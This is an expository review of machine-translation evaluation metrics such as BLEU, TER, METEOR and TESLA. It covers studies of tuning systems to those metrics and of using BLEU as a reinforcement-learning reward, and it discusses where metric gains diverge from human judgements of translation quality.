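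Word error rate (WER) is the minimum number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. It conflicts with BLEU partly because the two metrics treat length differently. Output B from the first section was *owing to the strike the panel delayed the vote until next week*. The reference puts the strike at the end, and WER doesn't count moving a phrase as a single edit, so B needs ten edits to match the 12-word reference, a WER of 83%. Removing B's first four words cuts this to six edits, a WER of 50%, but lowers BLEU from 0.38 to 0.33 because the brevity penalty outweighs the gain in precision. On this sentence, tuning to WER therefore favours leaving out the reason for the delay, while tuning to BLEU favours keeping it.

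### Length follows the metric

Mauser, Hasan and Ney ran a larger version of Och's comparison in *Automatic Evaluation Measures for Statistical Machine Translation System Optimization* (2008), using a phrase-based Chinese-to-English system. They tuned it on about 1,000 news sentences with four reference translations each and tested it on a similar set from another year. Their metrics included NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rarer, more informative word sequences, and translation edit rate (TER), which resembles WER but counts moving a whole block of words as a single edit. Lower scores are better for TER and WER.

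| Tuned to | BLEU | TER | WER | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 35.9 | 56.7 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| NIST | 35.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 | 31.3 |
| TER | 34.6 | 55.7 | 62.0 | 29.2 |
| WER | 33.2 | 55.5 | 61.0 | 27.4 |
| BLEU and TER combined | 35.4 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 30.2 |

Tuning to WER instead of BLEU improved WER by 2.1 points, but it lowered BLEU by 2.7 points and made the sentences 14% shorter. Tuning to a metric also didn't always produce the best score on that metric. The system tuned to WER had a slightly better TER than the one tuned to TER.

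Mauser and colleagues also tracked the other scores while they optimised one. Most of these improved too, but some got worse again in later iterations. A plausible explanation is that the starting weights were bad by any standard, so the first corrections helped on every metric, and only the later ones exploited peculiarities of the target metric. Mauser and colleagues recommended the sum of BLEU and TER as an all-round target. They described the quality of the various outputs as comparable, but they had no human ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers would have preferred the longer or shorter sentences.

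### Newer metrics as targets

By 2010 several metrics agreed with human judgements better than BLEU did, and the natural hope was that tuning to them would give better translations. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, tested this with human judges. They tuned a Chinese-to-English system with 14 features and an Arabic-to-English one with 16, using the same series of random starting points for every metric. The targets included BLEU with different maximum phrase lengths, NIST, WER and TER, along with two newer families:

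- TERp extends TER by accepting synonyms, related word forms and paraphrases. A version called TERpA has edit costs fitted to human judgements.
- METEOR pairs up the words of output and reference, also accepting synonyms and related forms. It combines precision with recall, the share of the reference's words that the output contains. One version, "ranking METEOR", has settings fitted to human rankings from WMT 2007.

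Systems did well on metrics similar to the one they were tuned to and often badly on the rest. On the Chinese test set, the system tuned to standard METEOR had a TER of 84.7, where lower is better, against 71.3 for the one tuned to TER. Among similar metrics, the exact target mattered less, and tuning to a metric didn't always produce the best score on it. The system tuned to BLEU with sequences of up to three words scored 0.7 points higher on standard four-word BLEU than the one tuned to four-word BLEU itself.

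For the human evaluation, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared translations of 200 sentences per language in pairs. They saw a reference translation and picked the version that was easier to read and better conveyed its content. Three workers judged each pair. These are some of the results, with BLEU meaning the standard four-word version:

| Source language | Preferred target | Other target | Share preferring the first | p |
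|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Ranking METEOR | TERp | 60.0% | 0.003 |
| Chinese | BLEU | TERp | 57.5% | 0.02 |
| Chinese | BLEU | Ranking METEOR | 54.5% | 0.11 |
| Arabic | BLEU | Ranking METEOR | 62.0% | < 0.001 |
| Arabic | TERp | BLEU | 51.0% | 0.42 |

Cer and colleagues concluded that BLEU and NIST were still the best general choice, and that a metric's better agreement with people doesn't imply better translations from systems tuned to it. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. They reported 25 comparisons, and among that many a p-value of 0.02 is not strong evidence. Results from tuning to TERp also varied widely. Over five tuning runs, the BLEU of systems tuned to it had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 0.3 for systems tuned to BLEU, so an unlucky run may explain part of TERp's poor result. The Arabic result for ranking METEOR, whose settings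 had been chosen to match human rankings, is harder to dismiss. TERpA, also fitted to people's judgements, did no better than plain TERp.

The system itself is part of the explanation. TER agrees better with human judgments because it allows for moved phrases, yet judges saw no real difference between systems tuned to TERp and systems tuned to WER, which makes no such allowance. Cer and colleagues suspected that phrase-based systems lacked the features to benefit from this allowance during tuning. If no setting of a system's 14 weights makes it reorder phrases more sensibly, tuning it to a metric that recognises sensible reordering will help little.

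### TESLA beats BLEU, then loses to it

A year later, Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng (2011) reported the opposite result in *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation*, which tested their own family of metrics, TESLA. The simplest, TESLA-M, matches word sequences as BLEU does but also gives credit for synonyms. It multiplies a sequence's weight by 0.1 for each function word in it (such as *the* or *of*), and gives recall much more weight than precision. The fuller TESLA-F adds paraphrases and a language-model score, with weights learned from human rankings.

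They tuned Joshua, an open-source hierarchical system, separately to BLEU, TER and both TESLA metrics for translation from French, Spanish and German into English. Each sentence had one reference translation. Twelve judges, four per language pair, ranked the four outputs for 200 test sentences in random order, with ties allowed.

| Source language | TESLA-M version preferred | BLEU version preferred | BLEU score, tuned to BLEU | BLEU score, tuned to TESLA-M |
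|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 52.1% | 29.1% | 0.524 | 0.501 |
| Spanish | 50.6% | 31.0% | 0.564 | 0.525 |
| German | 36.9% | 28.1% | 0.496 | 0.456 |

Judges preferred the system with the lower BLEU score in all three languages, and each preference was statistically significant. The German result deserves less weight because the judges agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, but the French and Spanish results are clear.

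Length again seems to explain much of the difference. Systems tuned to BLEU and TER averaged about 22 words per sentence, like the human translations, and those tuned to TESLA averaged more than 26. Yet Liu and colleagues often found the shorter output too short, because it dropped function words and used terse paraphrases. One BLEU-tuned translation described a state as unable to "act without money", where the TESLA-tuned one had "act without this money". A phrase-based system apparently could not be as concise as human translators without losing content, so their average length was a poor guide to how long its sentences should be.

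TESLA-M had a small advantage over BLEU as a measure. In the 2010 contest, its system-level correlation with human judgments for translation into English was 0.93, compared with 0.89 for BLEU. Its advantage as a tuning target was much larger than those figures would suggest. TER and BLEU work on quite different principles, but systems tuned to them produced identical translations for 69% of the French test sentences. Similarity between two metrics on paper is therefore a poor guide to how similar the systems tuned to them will be.

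Liu and colleagues hoped their result would persuade the field to move away from BLEU. The same year, WMT's *Invitation-only Task* (2011), the announcement of a pilot contest, asked metric developers to each tune the same system to their own metric, so that people could compare the results. The system was again Joshua, this time translating Urdu into English, with four references for each tuning sentence. The organisers added two baselines tuned to BLEU, one using all four references and one using a single reference. The table gives the share of comparisons that each entry won or tied, and the share it won outright.

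| Tuned to | Won or tied | Won |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, four references | 79% | 28% |
| BLEU, one reference | 77% | 27% |
| Meteor | 76% | 27% |
| CDER | 76% | 26% |
| SemPOS with BLEU | 74% | 29% |
| DCP | 73% | 27% |
| TESLA-F | 68% | 28% |
| ROSE | 5% | 0% |

Apart from ROSE, the entries are close, and judges called 47% of comparisons between systems a tie. The organisers thought the Urdu translations might have been too poor for people to tell apart. Dahlmeier, Liu and Ng (2011) pointed out in *TESLA at WMT 2011* that TESLA-F came seventh of eight with ties included and second on outright wins. But in the direct comparison with BLEU, judges preferred the BLEU-tuned version 32% of the time and the TESLA-tuned version 19%. Dahlmeier and colleagues suggested that the Urdu references were of lower quality than those in their own study, and that weights learned from the 2008 rankings might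 not carry over to Urdu.

At the same workshop, organisers also tested metrics in the usual way, on the output of finished systems. For European languages into English, TESLA-F's average system-level correlation with human judgments was 0.86 and BLEU's was 0.69. ROSE's was 0.70, about the same as BLEU's, but the system tuned to ROSE produced overlong, garbled text and lost nearly every comparison. A programming fault may have caused this, but the usual test had not revealed the problem.

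WMT ran further tuning contests in 2015 and 2016, for Czech and English. Baselines tuned to BLEU with MIRA, an optimiser for large feature sets, were among the best entries for translation into English. BLEU had been outdated as a measure for years by then, but it was still hard to beat as a tuning target for statistical systems.

### Agreement on finished systems

Denkowski and Lavie (2011), in *Meteor 1.3*, came closest to isolating the reason. (METEOR had by then become Meteor.) They had a single metric with adjustable settings, so they could fit it to different purposes and try each version as a target. One version had settings that best reproduced human rankings. Another, meant for tuning, was deliberately balanced: it gave equal weight to precision and recall, and to content words and function words. They tuned a phrase-based Urdu-to-English system three times to each version and averaged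 the scores. These are the results on newswire:

| Tuned to | BLEU | TER (lower is better) | Meteor 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 23.7 | 72.5 | 50.5 |
| Meteor, fitted to human rankings | 19.3 | 94.6 | 49.8 |
| Meteor, balanced | 24.9 | 69.5 | 51.3 |

Tuning to the version of Meteor fitted to human judgments gave the worst results on all three scores, one of which was an earlier version of Meteor. A TER of 94.6 means that turning the output into the reference would take nearly as many edits as the reference has words. No humans judged the output, so "worst" rests on automatic scores, but a system that does badly on three different metrics probably translates badly.

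The culprit is likely to be the weight on recall. Before a penalty for scattered matches, Meteor combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

$$F = \frac{P\,R}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha) R}$$

and a higher $\alpha$ gives recall more influence. The version fitted to rankings has $\alpha=0.85$, and the balanced one has $\alpha=0.5$. Suppose that an output of 20 words matches 12 words of a 20-word reference. Precision and recall are both 0.6, so $F$ is 0.6 for any $\alpha$. Now pad the output with ten more words, of which two happen to match. Precision drops to 14/30 and recall rises to 14/20. With $\alpha=0.5$ the score falls to 0.56, but with $\alpha=0.85$ it rises to 0.65, although eight of the ten added words are wrong.

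Such a loophole does no harm when the metric is used only for evaluation. Denkowski and Lavie observed that the systems whose output people had ranked were mostly tuned to BLEU. Padding lowers BLEU's precision, so hardly any of these systems would have padded their output, and high recall in that data was a sign that a translation had captured the content. Fitting the metric's settings to the data therefore rightly gave recall a large weight. MERT then searched for system weights that raise recall by any means, and the easiest is to add words. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The absurdly long dummy translations that Chiang and colleagues proposed for metric tests in 2008 would have supplied some of the padded examples missing from the data.

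TESLA-M puts a similar weight on recall, and the judges of French and Spanish liked the longer sentences it led to, so such a weight isn't bad in itself. Extra length can restore missing words or add junk, depending on the system and the language, and a correlation computed on other systems' output can't show which will happen. That correlation also depends mostly on large differences between systems with different designs and training data. Tuning one system produces smaller differences of a few kinds, such as length and the use of function words. A metric can rank finished systems well and still misjudge these smaller differences.

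### Paraphrased references

Developers can also change the target by keeping BLEU and changing the references. Human translators often stay close to the wording and order of the source, so a system that translates literally will match their text more often than one that translates freely. Researchers at Google asked people to paraphrase the reference translations. *Google Translate Improvement Via Paraphrasing*, an article in the translation trade publication Slator, reports that automatic scores computed against the paraphrases agreed better with human judgement and no longer favoured translations that follow the reference's wording.

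That is again agreement on finished output, and the experiments with TERp and Meteor give reason to doubt that it would carry over to development. In 2020 Freitag and colleagues at Google therefore used the paraphrases in developing English-to-German neural systems. They chose one system's design by BLEU against ordinary references and another's by BLEU against paraphrased references. The system developed on paraphrases scored about five points lower on ordinary BLEU, but human raters judged it significantly better. A team that followed ordinary BLEU would have rejected the better system, since five points was far more than the gains most papers reported at the time.

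## Reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward

From 2015, researchers followed ordinary training with a second stage to optimise neural systems for BLEU. In this stage, the network translates sentences and receives a score based on BLEU for each translation. The method comes from reinforcement learning (RL), where a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

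### Two mismatches in ordinary training

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) pointed out two ways ordinary training differs from how people use and evaluate the system.

In training, the model learns to predict each word from the words that precede it in the reference. When it translates a new sentence, there is no reference, so it has to predict each word from its own earlier output. Suppose the reference begins *the committee postponed the vote* and the model has written *the committee the*. It now has to continue from a kind of beginning that never occurred in training, and one mistake can easily lead to another. Ranzato and colleagues called this problem exposure bias, because training never exposes the model to its own output.

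The other mismatch is that developers train the model word by word but judge it by the BLEU of whole translations. As with the maximum likelihood training of statistical systems, a wrong output that nearly matches the reference gets no more credit than gibberish.

An existing method, Data as Demonstrator (DAD), addressed only exposure bias. During training, it replaces some of the preceding reference words with the model's own predictions, but it still trains the model to predict the next word in the reference. If the reference is *I took a long walk* and the model has produced *I took a walk*, DAD trains it to add a second *walk*.

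### Maximising expected BLEU

MERT copes with the jumps in BLEU by calculating where they all are, which is impossible with millions of parameters. RL avoids the jumps by maximising an average. A neural model gives every possible translation $\mathbf{y}$ of a source sentence $\mathbf{x}$ some probability, so one can define its expected reward as

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{\mathbf{y}} P_\theta(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})\,r(\mathbf{y})$$

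where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $r(\mathbf{y})$ for the score of $\mathbf{y}$ against the reference. The full objective adds this up over all training sentences. A small change in the parameters changes the probabilities slightly, and therefore $J$ too, even though the score of each individual translation is fixed.

Nobody can compute the sum directly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{80}$ possible outputs of 20 words. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient from samples instead:

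$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{y}\sim P_\theta}\big[(r(\mathbf{y})-b)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})\big]$$

The model generates a translation by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities. The algorithm then treats this translation as the reference and makes the same update as in ordinary training, multiplied by $r(\mathbf{y})-b$. The baseline $b$ is usually an estimate of the average reward. The update makes a translation more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities add up to 1, but it makes individual updates less erratic.

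Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, took a related approach from statistical translation. Minimum risk training (MRT) draws a set $S$ of candidate translations for each sentence and compares them with one another. It minimises the expected loss, or risk,

$$\tilde R(\theta)=\sum_{\mathbf{y}\in S} Q(\mathbf{y})\,\Delta(\mathbf{y}),\qquad Q(\mathbf{y})=\frac{P_\theta(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\mathbf{y}'\in S}P_\theta(\mathbf{y}'\mid\mathbf{x})^{\alpha}}$$

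where $\Delta$ is a loss such as BLEU with a minus sign. The exponent $\alpha$ prevents one candidate from dominating. If one translation is 10,000 times as probable as another, which is common for whole sentences, then with $\alpha=1$ it receives 10,000 times the weight. With $\alpha=0.005$, the value Shen and colleagues chose, it receives only about 5% more. The loss can come from any metric, including the learned metrics that *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) later examined by this method.

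### One update with three candidates

In a simplified version of the earlier example about the committee and the strike, the model can produce only candidates A, B and D. Each candidate has one adjustable model score, and these scores determine the probabilities as in a log-linear model. The gradient for each model score is the candidate's probability times its BLEU minus the average BLEU, or p × (BLEU − 0.531) in this example.

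| Candidate | BLEU | Probability | BLEU minus average | Gradient | Probability after a step of size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong meaning) | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.169 | +0.034 | 0.25 |
| B (correct paraphrase) | 0.38 | 0.50 | −0.151 | −0.076 | 0.36 |
| D (correct, close to reference) | 0.67 | 0.30 | +0.139 | +0.042 | 0.39 |

The update raises expected BLEU from 0.531 to 0.573. It also makes the mistranslation more likely, reducing the chance of a correct translation from 80% to 75%. Further updates would eventually put almost all the probability on A, which has the highest BLEU. A real model can't adjust its probabilities for one sentence as freely, because it uses the same parameters to translate millions of others.

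REINFORCE would approximate this update from a single sample. If it drew B, the baseline of 0.531 would make the update negative and B less likely. Without a baseline, B would become more likely because its reward of 0.38 is positive, and the larger rewards of A and D would outweigh this only over many samples. MRT with $\alpha=0.005$ would weight the three candidates almost equally. The unweighted average of their rewards is 0.583, which A exceeds by 0.117 and D by 0.087, so A would get the biggest push even though the model gives it the lowest probability of the three.

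### The first gains

Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge on its own, because a network with random parameters practically never produces a translation that earns any reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Their solution was MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), which begins with ordinary training until the model is reasonably good. It then uses REINFORCE for the last two or three words of each sentence and ordinary training for the rest, and gradually extends REINFORCE towards the beginning until it covers the whole sentence.

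On subtitles of German talks translated into English, MIXER raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73. DAD reached 20.12 on the same data without using BLEU in training. Most of the improvement could therefore be had by exposing the model to its own output during training, and the BLEU reward may have contributed only the last 0.6 points. Ranzato and colleagues also trained models to write headlines and found that, like tuned statistical systems, they specialised in the metric used to train them. A model trained on ROUGE-2, which measures recall of two-word sequences, had a BLEU of 5.80, compared with 8.16 for ordinary training and 9.32 for training on BLEU.

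Shen and colleagues reported the largest gains. Using MRT with 100 samples per sentence, they raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points over ordinary training on five Chinese-to-English test sets. They also tried other metrics as the loss, but training on BLEU gave the best results, even when they evaluated with TER. The model trained on BLEU had a better TER (53.5) than the one trained on TER (53.8). They suggested that this was because they trained on scores for single sentences but evaluated on whole test sets.

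Shen and colleagues also asked two people to compare translations of 100 sentences without knowing which system had produced them. One preferred the MRT version in 54% of cases and the version from ordinary training in 22%, and the other evaluator's figures were almost the same. In one example, MRT correctly produced the reference's phrase "two senate foreign affairs policy assistants", while ordinary training produced "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant". The comparison is small, but a preference of more than two to one is unlikely to be due to chance, and it accompanied a very large gain in BLEU.

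Later gains were smaller. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) tested MRT and four other objectives that score whole translations. All five beat ordinary training, and the best and worst were only 0.3 points apart. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) applied REINFORCE to Transformers, by then the strongest models.

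| Study | Task | Ordinary training | With BLEU reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues | German–English talks | 17.74 | 20.73 | 2.99 |
| Shen and colleagues | Chinese–English, average of five test sets | 31.75 | 38.14 | 6.39 |
| Shen and colleagues | English–French | 29.88 | 31.30 | 1.42 |
| Shen and colleagues | English–German | 16.45 | 18.02 | 1.57 |
| Edunov and colleagues | German–English talks, small older network | 23.93 | 26.68 | 2.75 |
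| Edunov and colleagues | German–English talks, newer network | 32.23 | 32.84 | 0.61 |
| Edunov and colleagues | English–French | 40.58 | 40.95 | 0.37 |
| Wu, Tian and colleagues | English–German | 27.02 | 27.48 | 0.46 |
| Wu, Tian and colleagues | English–Chinese | 34.12 | 34.63 | 0.51 |
| Wu, Tian and colleagues | Chinese–English | 24.29 | 25.04 | 0.75 |

Edunov and colleagues' two results on German talks can be compared with each other, unlike BLEU scores for different languages and test sets. Starting from a much better network reduced the gain from 2.75 BLEU points to 0.61. The smaller gain is still too large to be due to chance, since repeated runs had a standard deviation of only about 0.1.

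Most teams ended up mixing the BLEU reward with ordinary training. In a trial with five candidates per sentence, Edunov and colleagues gained 0.24 points from MRT alone and 0.64 from a weighted combination. They also found that MRT failed when they included the reference in each set of candidates, as Shen and colleagues had done. The model learned to give a low probability to nearly every output while keeping the reference slightly more probable than the other candidates. This satisfies the objective, which depends only on relative probabilities within the set, but it ruins the model's own translations.

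### Google's system and its human raters

Google replaced its phrase-based translation service with a neural one in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described the new system and tested whether RL would improve it further. The network was far larger than those in the earlier studies, and was trained on 36 million sentence pairs for English to French and 5 million for English to German.

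Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, they used a reward of their own called GLEU. It pools all sequences of one to four words, computes their precision and recall, and takes the smaller of the two. In the running example, a twelve-word output or reference contains 42 such sequences. The mistranslation A matches 32 and scores 0.76. Paraphrase C, whose BLEU is 0, scores 11/42, or 0.26. The fragment *because of the strike* has perfect precision but a recall of only 10/42, so it scores 0.24 without any brevity penalty. GLEU thus fixes two technical problems with sentence-level BLEU, but like BLEU it scores A above a correct paraphrase.

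After ordinary training had converged, a second stage maximised the expected GLEU plus a small share of the ordinary objective. The baseline was the mean reward of 15 sampled translations. For English to French, ordinary training took about six days on 96 graphics processors, and the RL stage took another three days. These are the BLEU scores on test text, for single models (averaged over eight) and for an ensemble, in which eight models translate together:

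| | Before RL | After RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, single model | 38.95 | 39.92 | +0.97 |
| English–German, single model | 24.67 | 24.60 | −0.07 |
| English–French, ensemble | 40.35 | 41.16 | +0.81 |
| English–German, ensemble | 26.20 | 26.30 | +0.10 |

The German model had gained about 0.4 points on development text, but this didn't carry over to the test set.

Part of the French gain was also available with much less computation, by adjusting two settings in the search for the most probable translation. One corrects the search's bias towards short output, and the other penalises translations that leave source words untranslated. On development text, adjusting them raised the BLEU of the ordinary model from 30.3 to 31.4, but that of the RL model only from 32.0 to 32.2, apparently because RL had already taught the model much of what the settings do. RL's gain was 0.8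 points with the settings and 1.7 without them.

People fluent in both languages rated four French translations of each of 500 sentences, shown side by side, on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Version | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural ensemble before RL | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural ensemble after RL | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

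BLEU rose by 0.81 points, but the human rating fell very slightly. Wu, Schuster and colleagues offered three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain might be too small for people to notice, and BLEU might not match quality as people perceive it.

In the table's other rows, moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59, or about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, the RL gain should have raised the rating by about 0.14. The paper does not report how much the ratings varied. If the difference between the two ratings of a sentence had a standard deviation of one point, which seems generous for two such similar systems, the average over 500 sentences would have a standard error of about 0.045. A true improvement of 0.14 would then probably have shown up. The most likely explanation is that a point of BLEU gained through RL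 raised the rating less than a point gained by building a better system. One comparison in one language pair can't establish this firmly, and the result is also compatible with a small real improvement from RL.

Google's team left RL out of their tests on production data because the experiment cast doubt on whether it improved translations or only BLEU scores. The models without RL made about 60% fewer errors than the old service.

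The Google result and the one from Shen and colleagues don't necessarily conflict. If a system drops and repeats phrases, reducing these errors can raise BLEU by several points and make the translations better for readers. Once the system has mostly stopped making them, more of any further gain in BLEU comes from matching the reference's wording.

### The constant-reward test

None of these studies checked whether the reward was responsible for the gains. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by replacing the BLEU reward with a constant reward of 1 for every output. Their German-to-English Transformer started at a BLEU of 30.31. Training raised it to 30.73 with the BLEU reward and to 30.72 with the constant reward.

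Their explanation is that RL makes the model's probabilities more peaked, so words that were already likely become more likely. Suppose the most likely next word has a probability of 0.9 and every reward is 1, with no baseline. Nine times out of ten, REINFORCE samples this word and raises its model score a little. One time in ten, it samples another word and lowers the top word's score by nine times as much. The average change is zero, but training rarely samples the same context (the source sentence and the words so far) more than a few times, so in most contexts the top word only gains. In the experiment with the real reward, the average entropy of the next-word distribution, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

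It is less obvious why sharpening the distribution would raise BLEU, since the most probable word stays the same. But sharpening can change the result of beam search, the usual way to generate a translation. Beam search keeps several partial translations at each step and finally picks the one with the highest total score. Choshen and colleagues cited earlier work on language models in which sharpening the probabilities brought similar gains, but they did not trace the mechanism in translation.

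They also simulated the choice of a single word to see how much RL could teach a model in principle. The vocabulary had 30,715 words, with starting probabilities taken from a real model. The reward was 2 for the best word, 1 for the other words in the initial top ten, and 0 for the rest. After 100,000 steps, REINFORCE had moved the best word to the top only if it had started in second place. A word that started below fourth place gained hardly any probability, even after a million steps, because the algorithm almost never sampled it. In the real model, when the first choice was wrong, the right word was outside the top three about half the time. RL would therefore fix near misses but leave more serious errors alone. This only partly fits the shrinking gains of earlier years, because better models should also have more near misses.

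The third criticism is that MRT is not guaranteed to maximise expected reward, which Choshen and colleagues proved with a counterexample. In it, a model with one parameter $\theta$ produces three outputs with probabilities $\theta$, $2\theta^2$ and $1-\theta-2\theta^2$ and rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5. Expected reward is highest at $\theta=0.25$, where it is 0.5625, but MRT with samples of two settles at about $\theta=0.295$, where it is only slightly lower, at 0.5605. The proof gives little evidence about how MRT performs in practice.

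### The reply, and what it settled

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test on two models. One had already received ordinary training on the German talks that they then used for RL. The other had been trained on data from the 2015 WMT contest, so the talks were new to it. They tested both on held-out talks. The last column shows how much the average probability of the most likely word, a measure of peakedness, rose for the second model.

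| Training | BLEU, talks familiar | BLEU, talks new | Rise in top probability, talks new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward and baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| MRT | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |
| Ordinary training on the new references | – | 29.38 | 25% |

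The constant reward made the second model more peaked than any other treatment did, but BLEU fell during training at the usual learning rate and rose by only 0.09 points on average at a lower one. The real reward raised BLEU by up to 6.7 points, so peakedness can't explain the gains on new material. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that low-ranked words could move up if training drew unlikely words more often, by flattening the probabilities slightly before each draw.

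The baseline accounts for some of the disagreement. Without one, every reward from BLEU is positive or zero, so training never pushes the model away from a bad translation. Adding a baseline raised the score on the new talks by nearly two points. Choshen and colleagues had found that a baseline which brought the average reward to zero stopped their model from learning at all, while Wu, Tian and colleagues had found that a baseline made no difference. All three teams used Transformers, so the effect evidently depends on other details of the set-up that nobody has fully identified.

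The exchange settled that a model can learn from a BLEU reward when it has a lot to learn. The original suspicion remains for the more usual case, a good model that has already trained on the same data. Both studies found gains of about half a point in that case, and in one of them a meaningless reward did just as well. A half-point gain from RL is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned from the reward.

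Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues followed up the idea that vocabulary size is the main obstacle to RL in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (2022). They initialized the network's final layer with one that treats similar words alike, so that rewarding one word also affects its near-synonyms. RL then gained 1.5 BLEU points on average, and human evaluation also showed an improvement.

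Using BLEU as the reward also has a practical drawback, because it requires references. Anyone who has references for the new material can train on them directly, which worked better than any form of RL in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's table. They argued that RL would be most useful where no references exist but some other reward does, such as user ratings. BLEU can't be the reward there, and their experiment used it only as a stand-in for such a reward.

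Neither side of the exchange asked people to judge the translations. Wang and Sennrich (2020) had done so for MRT in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on computing manuals, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. Neural systems often hallucinate on such unfamiliar text, that is, they produce fluent sentences unrelated to the source. A verse telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth came out as "Do not drive or use machines", a phrase typical of medicine leaflets.

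Two native German speakers checked 500 translations from each system. MRT reduced hallucinations from 33% to 26% of translations in the stronger model and from 35% to 29% in the weaker one. MRT did not change BLEU on medical text and added only 0.5 to 0.8 points on the other texts, so BLEU barely reflected a change that readers would care about.

Wang and Sennrich traced the problem to exposure bias. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the words of correct translations with those it gave to the words of random medical sentences. After ordinary training, the model clearly preferred the correct translation only for the first few words, so if it started on a leaflet sentence, the later probabilities would do little to prevent it from finishing. MRT widened the gap at later positions. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the BLEU reward from that of training on the model's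 own output. Such training is probably not enough by itself, because Kiegeland and Kreutzer's constant-reward models also trained on their own output and did not improve.

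## Why BLEU stayed the standard after its faults were known

When researchers began to use BLEU as a reward for neural systems in 2015, detailed criticism of it had been in print for nearly a decade. Kaitchup's newsletter article *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU* draws on 37 critical papers from 2003 to 2022. Yet almost every machine translation paper of the 2010s reported BLEU, and most offered no other evidence of quality. This is an example of metric lock-in, in which a field keeps relying on a metric with known faults because results, tools and reviewing depend on it.

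### The critique of 2006

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. To show that it isn't sufficient, they counted how many different texts would get the same score.

A BLEU score does not depend on where in the reference a matching word sequence occurs. Cutting an output wherever two neighbouring words do not match a two-word sequence in the reference gives pieces that can go in any order without losing a match. An output of $k$ words with $b$ matching two-word sequences has $k-b$ such pieces, so $(k-b)!$ orders score at least as high as the original.

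Output B from the first section, *owing to the strike the panel delayed the vote until next week*, has 12 words and 5 matching word pairs. Keeping those pairs intact leaves 7 pieces, which can be arranged in 5,040 orders. One of them, *to panel the vote until next week owing the delayed the strike*, gets the same 0.38 score as the correct paraphrase.

Callison-Burch and colleagues used an example translation from Arabic, 18 words long counting punctuation marks, that can be reordered in 40,320 ways without lowering its BLEU score. Some translations by a leading system of the time had more than $10^{73}$ such orders. Words that don't match the reference can also be replaced without lowering the score. In the Arabic example, *black* and *helicopters* could replace *when* and *taken*. The number of orders shrinks as the output gets closer to the reference, so this problem matters most for poor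 translations.

No working system produces scrambled text like this, because its language model would give such text a very low score. Callison-Burch and colleagues presented the count as a theoretical point, then described two practical cases in which a system's BLEU score was misleading.

The first came from a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2005, both BLEU and human judges scored seven Arabic-to-English entries. The entry that the judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six were phrase-based statistical systems trained on the same parallel corpus, and most had been tuned to BLEU with MERT.

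The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in human scores that BLEU accounts for.

| Human score | All seven entries | Without the human-aided entry |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy (how much of the meaning comes across) | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Fluency | 0.002 | 0.74 |

One sentence from the contest shows how this could happen. In the reference translation, Iran had announced that its representative "would boycott" a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. The human-aided entry used "will not attend" and "interfering", which are correct but don't match the reference's wording. The system that came second on BLEU did not convey the boycott at all, yet it matched 27 single words, while the human-aided entry matched 24. The judges gave that system's translation twos and threes out of five, and the human-aided one fours and fives.

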